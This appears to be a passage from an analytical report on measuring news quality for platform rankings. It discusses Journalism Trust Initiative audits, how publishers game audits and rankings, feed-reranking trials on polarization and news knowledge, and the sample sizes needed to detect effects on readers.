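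Platforms have an interest in finding that their own rankings work, as publishers do in passing an audit. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders started the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) partly so that outside auditors could judge newsrooms. About 130 experts from the media, regulators and technology platforms wrote its standard in 2019. CEN, the European standards body, published it as a workshop agreement, which is not an official CEN standard (*Journalism Trust Initiative*, 2019).

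According to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *FAQ*, an outlet first assesses itself against 130 public criteria on matters such as ownership, fact-checking procedures and corrections. It can then publish its answers as a transparency report and hire an outside firm to verify them. The firm must meet an international standard for certification bodies. A certificate lasts two years, with at least one further check during that time.

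In 2026, the Journalism Trust Initiative reported that more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries used its standard and more than 900 had published reports. The outside audit is optional, and far fewer outlets seem to complete it. Of more than 100 Ukrainian outlets taking part, the initiative counted 67 with reports and 12 with certificates. One of the 12, Status Quo, said that the audit had led it to write down rules its staff had understood only intuitively. Written rules may help a newsroom work more carefully, but they are not evidence that the newsroom is doing so.

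JTI's auditors examine documents and procedures that are unavailable to any article classifier, so they use different evidence. But they check whether a newsroom has a procedure for verifying facts, not whether the price in the bus story is right. The outlet also knows every criterion in advance, decides when to apply, and chooses and pays the auditor. Accreditation limits how lenient an auditor can be, but an outlet can still switch auditors when its certificate expires.

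JTI also offers its certificates to platforms as a ranking signal. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which combine 28 ratings and lists of websites, already give certified outlets the top mark for the JTI component and leave out those that have only assessed themselves. This rewards outlets for accepting an outside check. But once a platform uses the certificate in its ranking score, it needs other evidence to audit that score.

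Studies of what an outlet publishes can supply some of that evidence. SWI swissinfo.ch, a Swiss public news site, announced its renewed JTI certificate together with a score of 7.8 in the University of Zurich's annual study of media quality. A platform could keep auditors independent of itself and the outlets by paying into a fund and letting a university or press council choose the reviewers and publish their findings.

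### When the audit becomes the target

Producers who adapt to a ranking will probably adapt to an audit too. The TAAS shows how easily this could happen, since new questions every year did not help much when they resembled the old ones. After a few rounds, sites would know that reviewers check prices and quotations, and might take care over only those.

Reviewers can rotate what they check, for example prices in one round and photo captions in the next. Sites must not know the order in advance, or they will be careless about whatever is not due for checking. Rotation also makes results harder to compare, since support could fall between rounds only because captions are less well supported than prices. Texas dealt with a similar problem by including some unpublished questions in each test and using them to link one year's results to the next. Auditors could likewise check a few types of claim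 in every round without saying which.

Another response to gaming is to keep the criteria secret, but this can also discourage real improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models a lender that can tell rejected applicants how to qualify. The advice also helps applicants who only want to look qualified, so a self-interested lender often withholds it. Applicants who would have improved then lose an honest way to qualify, and some of them fake their qualifications instead.

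A platform can avoid most of this by publishing what counts as support for a claim and hiding only which stories and claims its reviewers will check. It has no reason to hide how often it audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that producers respond to the chance of detection they expect, so a secret audit deters them less than an announced one if they underestimate that chance.

Auditors can also use several sources of evidence at once. To check a price, they might compare it with the contract, call the bus company and look at the council's accounts. If each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false price and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is above the 20% threshold in the loan example, which a single check would not reach. But if the company and the accounts give the same wrong figure, the extra checks add little.

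Aiming at an audit is harmless, and even welcome, when the easiest way to pass is to do the work. If a site cannot predict which claims reviewers will compare with the contract, it has to get nearly all of them right to pass. It may still narrow its coverage, just as Klein and colleagues warn that schools neglect subjects outside the test. The *Courier* could pass every audit by reporting only what public documents contain. Counting its checkable claims and recording its topics would reveal the change, but not how much the missing stories had mattered to the town.

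## What readers gain as the test of quality

Auditors can check the price in the *Courier*'s bus story against the contract, but that doesn't show whether anyone in Eastport learned the price from the story. Informing readers is a large part of why people want good journalism. A reader outcome is a measured effect of content on its readers, such as what they know or how they regard their opponents.

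Better sourcing should leave readers with more true beliefs and a better sense of which sources to rely on. Better balance should help them understand the other side's reasons and the strength of the evidence, and civil discussion might make them regard opponents less harshly. If a new ranking rule has improved content in a way that matters to readers, some of these effects should appear. A site can add links or polite phrases in seconds, but these effects are hard to fake because they are measured by testing readers, for example with a quiz two weeks later.

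### What readers know and what they think of the content

Suppose researchers show a padded version of the bus story to some Eastport residents and a reported version to others. The padded story has six links and repeats the press release's price, $2.4 million a year. The reported story has one link, to the contract, and gives the real price, $2.9 million. The researchers then ask both groups how much the town will pay and how trustworthy the story seemed. Residents who read the padded story may well rate it as more trustworthy than the other group rates the reported one, yet give the wrong price. Only the price question measures a reader outcome. The trust rating is readers' opinion of the content, which mimicry can also raise.

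Readers respond to the appearance of sourcing. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found news articles with explicit citations more credible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions, and gave some of them answers with citations taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with these random citations more than answers with no citations. They checked where a citation led in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, and tended to trust an answer less when they had checked.

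People who know a subject may be harder to fool. In *SciArena* (2025), users compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred relevant, correctly placed citations. Users of *Search Arena*, by contrast, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues also studied scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations.

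Asking readers for their opinions can also miss a real gain. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Some followed news organisations, and others followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. Compared with the second group, the first learned more about current affairs and got better at telling true stories from false ones, but did not feel significantly better informed.

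Opinions are a better guide to civility, since informed readers who call a thread respectful are measuring the quality itself.

### Five rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* measured how five alternative rankings affected readers. It recruited 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension and used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. It randomly assigned each person to the platforms' ordinary rankings or to one of the five alternatives, which changed that person's feeds on all three platforms. The experiment ran for six months around the November 2024 presidential election.

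The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations. Polarization here means affective polarization, or how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that Perspective scored highly for qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
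| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
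| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.024 |

The combined fall in polarization was statistically significant, but only Add News and the ranker that also lowered toxic posts had significant effects on their own. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

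The evidence that readers came to regard opponents less harshly is weaker than the headline result. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, significant only at the 10% level. About half of the change in the index came from participants cooling towards their own party, and their warming towards the other party was not significant by itself. The researchers also registered ten main outcomes in advance, so there was a fair chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The decline in reported experience would remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, but the fall in polarization would not.

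That decline is in people's answers to questions about whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization and the worst estimated effect on reported experience, so a platform that judged the rankers only by what users said about their feeds would have dropped it first.

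The trial could have missed a real effect on news knowledge. Participants saw five recent political headlines, two or three of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and said which events had really happened. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.07 standard deviations, so the rankers could have raised knowledge by twice as much as they lowered polarization without the trial detecting it. The quiz also covered only leading national stories, which many people would have heard about anyway, so it could not have detected whether a resident of Eastport learned the price of the buses.

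### Ten days on X

The combined effect is small, but an earlier trial gives some reason to believe it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to count how many of eight anti-democratic attitudes each political post expressed in 1,256 people's own X feeds. They treated posts with four or more as polarizing. Jia and colleagues had used the same eight attitudes on a mock feed.

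After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved polarizing posts far down some participants' feeds for a week and added more of them to other participants' feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group. Both confidence intervals come within 0.2 degrees of zero, but the two effects are more convincing together than either would be alone, because they are similar in size and opposite in direction.

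*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares its 1.5 points with this 2.11, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points also include cooling towards people's own party. The effect on feelings about the other party was therefore probably well under half as large in the Challenge's longer trial.

The timing of the questions also mattered. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarizing posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. A survey after the week ended found no significant difference in emotions. A platform would need to ask both during and after use to detect the effect and check whether it lasted.

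### Why these trials cannot show adaptation

In both trials, producers wrote for the platforms' ordinary rankings. A few thousand participants are a tiny part of any large producer's audience, so producers had no reason to write differently for them. Even if producers had adapted, the control group would have read the same changed posts, so comparing the groups would have missed most of the effect, however many readers the trials recruited.

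*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to such experiments, describes the method's limits. An extension normally works with posts the platform has already selected. If the platform selects for engagement, the calmest posts may never reach the extension. An extension also cannot change conditions for whole groups of users at once, which a study of equilibrium effects would require.

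Suppose 20 of 100 posts score highly for bridging, and 16 of those 20 are conciliatory. In a trial that moves the 20 to the top, 80% of the top posts readers see are conciliatory. Once a platform adopts the rule, the writers of another 20 posts learn to score highly. If they do it by becoming conciliatory, 36 of the top 40 posts (90%) are conciliatory, but if they only add polite openings, 16 of the 40 (40%) are. The trial's result is the same in both cases because it ended before these writers changed their posts.

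*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's paper on the longer trial, predicts larger effects if a platform adopts such rankings, partly because journalists and politicians might change their content to rank well. That is plausible only if most of them improve their content. The team had already dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. On a live platform, commenters could have raised that score just by writing more.

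A simulation suggests that a ranking can become a worse guide to quality as producers adapt to it. In *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranked documents, another repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Over the rounds, the features that the ranking rewarded became less closely related to quality, even though the ranker never changed. The pattern varied considerably across six subject areas, and no human readers took part.

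Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a project that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. If enough people chose these feeds, producers would have a reason to adapt to them, and researchers could compare later posts with any they had saved from before the launch.

### A trial that would test it

To test adaptation, researchers have to randomise producers first and readers afterwards. For a sourcing score, a trial could work like this:

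1. The platform gives sourcing more weight for a random half of its producers and tells them so.
2. Researchers save everything that both halves publish in the three months before the change, and again once producers have had time to adapt.
3. They match stories from the two periods by topic, such as public contracts or school closures.
4. They recruit readers who have seen none of these stories and randomly give each reader stories from one half of the producers and one period.
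5. They test what the readers know, once straight after reading and again two weeks later.

The readers see the stories in random order and without scores, so any difference comes from the content, not its position in a feed. The producers under the old rule serve as a comparison group, as the neighbouring county did in the audit. This matters because old stories may teach readers less simply because they are out of date.

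Step 1 is hard because both halves compete for places in the same feeds. Wang and Ba show that the problem gets worse when only a few producers are under the new rule. If the platform merges the two rankings by tossing a fair coin whenever both claim the same place, the small group's items rarely end up where the new rule would put them, so the platform has to give those items a better than even chance of winning the place.

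Matching stories on the number of links or named sources would remove the changes researchers want to test. Matching by topic is safer, but it can hide a site's avoidance of certain topics. If the *Courier* stops covering contracts, its old contract stories have no later match and drop out of the comparison. Researchers should report how many stories they could not match, and give some readers a random sample of everything each site published.

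### How many readers it takes

Suppose the researchers expect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about what the longer trial found for polarization. They want an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% test. If they compare two equal groups and ignore what readers thought beforehand, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400 readers

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of readers needed.

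Asking readers the same questions before the trial greatly reduces the number of people needed. If their earlier and later answers correlate at r, that number is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, each group needs about 6,300 people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* detected such a small effect with 9,386 participants largely because it compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, which gave a standard error of 0.012. Using only the final answers would have given a standard error of at least 0.023, even if everyone had completed the last survey, and only 3,739 did.

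Randomising producers requires still more readers, because people who read the same site are all affected by its peculiarities. If each site has 100 readers and 1% of the variation in answers comes from which site people read, the number needed in each group nearly doubles, from 17,400 to about 34,600, spread over about 346 sites. Comparing with stories from before the change can remove the constant differences between sites. But the trial then has four groups whose errors add up, so each needs about 34,800 readers, or about 139,000 in total, even if nothing else differs between sites.

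A large platform already has the readers, but independent researchers could hardly recruit so many. Getting the sample for the six-month trial meant contacting more than 250,000 people and cost over $400,000. The trial's researchers report that they more or less used up the capacity of the American market research industry for a few weeks.

A trial can be much smaller if it tests what readers know about a contract they have just read about, because that depends mostly on the story, whereas general attitudes have many causes besides one news site. For example, if 40% of readers of the old contract stories can give the right price and 50% of readers of the new ones can, a simple comparison needs fewer than 400 people in each group.

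### When outcomes mislead

The objection that content's effects are too small and slow to serve as a test is strong for general attitudes, but much weaker for knowledge of what the stories report. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines 77 treatments from 25 studies and finds an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which fades within two weeks. Those treatments were designed to change how people feel about the other party, so a better-sourced story about buses would probably have a smaller effect. If improved stories make up a tenth of what someone reads and the effect shrinks in proportion, from 0.03 to 0.003 standard deviations, a trial would need 1.7 million readers in each group to detect it.

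Outcomes also depend on topic. In the trial on X, 32% of the posts people saw were political and 10.6% were polarizing. Removing the polarizing posts alone would reduce the political share to about 24%, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing less politics. The rankers that replaced political posts with other political posts, Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes, had no significant effect on polarization. But Add News put more public affairs into people's feeds and had the largest estimated effect, so less politics cannot be the whole explanation. The differences between rankers are too uncertain to show how much seeing less politics contributed.

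A platform risks mistaking a publisher's avoidance of contentious subjects for improvement. If the *Courier* replaced its council coverage with recipes, its readers might well become less angry with their opponents.

Some qualities are also worth having regardless of their effect on readers' attitudes. If a commenter stops insulting people, those people are better off even if nobody's view of the other party changes. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested better wording to people in divisive political chats, who could accept, edit or ignore it. The suggestions improved the conversations, which the paper likewise calls a social good in itself. They also made participants more willing to understand opposing views and let others express them.

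Civility may have effects that a question about party warmth would miss. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, a respectful counterargument raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, and an evidence-based argument raised it by six points compared with an emotional one. To count as high quality, a reply had to be respectful, avoid attacking a party, and either give reasons or show some willingness to compromise.

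Lower hostility can be the wrong goal for accurate reporting. If the *Courier* proves that a councillor took money from the bus company, readers should think less of the councillor, and some will think less of the councillor's party. Meanwhile, an invented quotation in which a well-known Republican praises a Democrat might make Democrats warmer towards Republicans. A platform that judged stories only by warmth between parties would favour the false quotation over the accurate report.

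Finally, producers can game the outcome survey. If sites knew that a quiz would cover the week's top five headlines, they could print those headlines in a box on every page. Readers would score better without knowing any more about their town, much as Texas pupils did better on the state test than on the national one. To prevent this, researchers can write the questions after the stories have appeared, draw them from facts that matter to residents whether or not a site reported them, and keep each site's results out of its ranking. A site could then probably raise its readers' scores only by informing them.

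### Which null results count

If a well-run trial finds no effect on readers, whether that counts against improvement depends on how the quality is supposed to help them.

| Quality | Outcome to measure | Does a null result count against improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Whether the intended readers understand the text | Yes, strongly |
| Bridging | Whether each side understands or regards the other better | Yes, strongly |
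| Balance on questions of fact | How accurately readers judge expert agreement | Yes |
| Balance on questions of value | Whether readers can give each side's reasons | Yes |
| Accuracy and sourcing | Whether readers know the facts and can tell true claims from false ones | Yes, if enough claims changed |
| Civility | Hostility towards the other party | No |
| Disclosure of ownership | Whether readers know who owns the site | Hardly |

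A text has not become more readable for its intended readers if they understand it no better than before, whatever score a readability formula gives it. Similarly, Ovadya's case for bridging rests on what it does for people who disagree.

Gains in accuracy are harder to detect, because even a real improvement may change only a few claims. In the earlier audit example, the share of claims that were supported rose from 70% to 76%. If readers remember half of what they read, the share of claims that they both remember and have right rises from 35% to 38%. Detecting that 3-point gain takes about 4,000 readers in each group, with one claim per reader, so a null result from 400 would mean very little. Researchers should decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter, and treat a null result as evidence against improvement only if the confidence interval excludes that gain. Content can change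 belief accuracy. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (Wertz, Babińska and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from 48 Instagram campaigns that showed verified information to people who do not follow the news.

A quiz about prices will also show no gain if the *Courier* always had its prices right and its only change was to start linking to the contracts. To measure the benefit of the links, the researchers would have to ask readers to check a claim and see whether the links helped.

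A null result on hostility doesn't settle whether civility has improved, but if informed readers found the new comments no more respectful than the old ones, that would be evidence against improvement. Ownership notices mainly help the few people who look for them, such as a resident who wants to know whether the *Courier* and the bus company have the same owner, so a survey of ordinary readers would probably miss that benefit.
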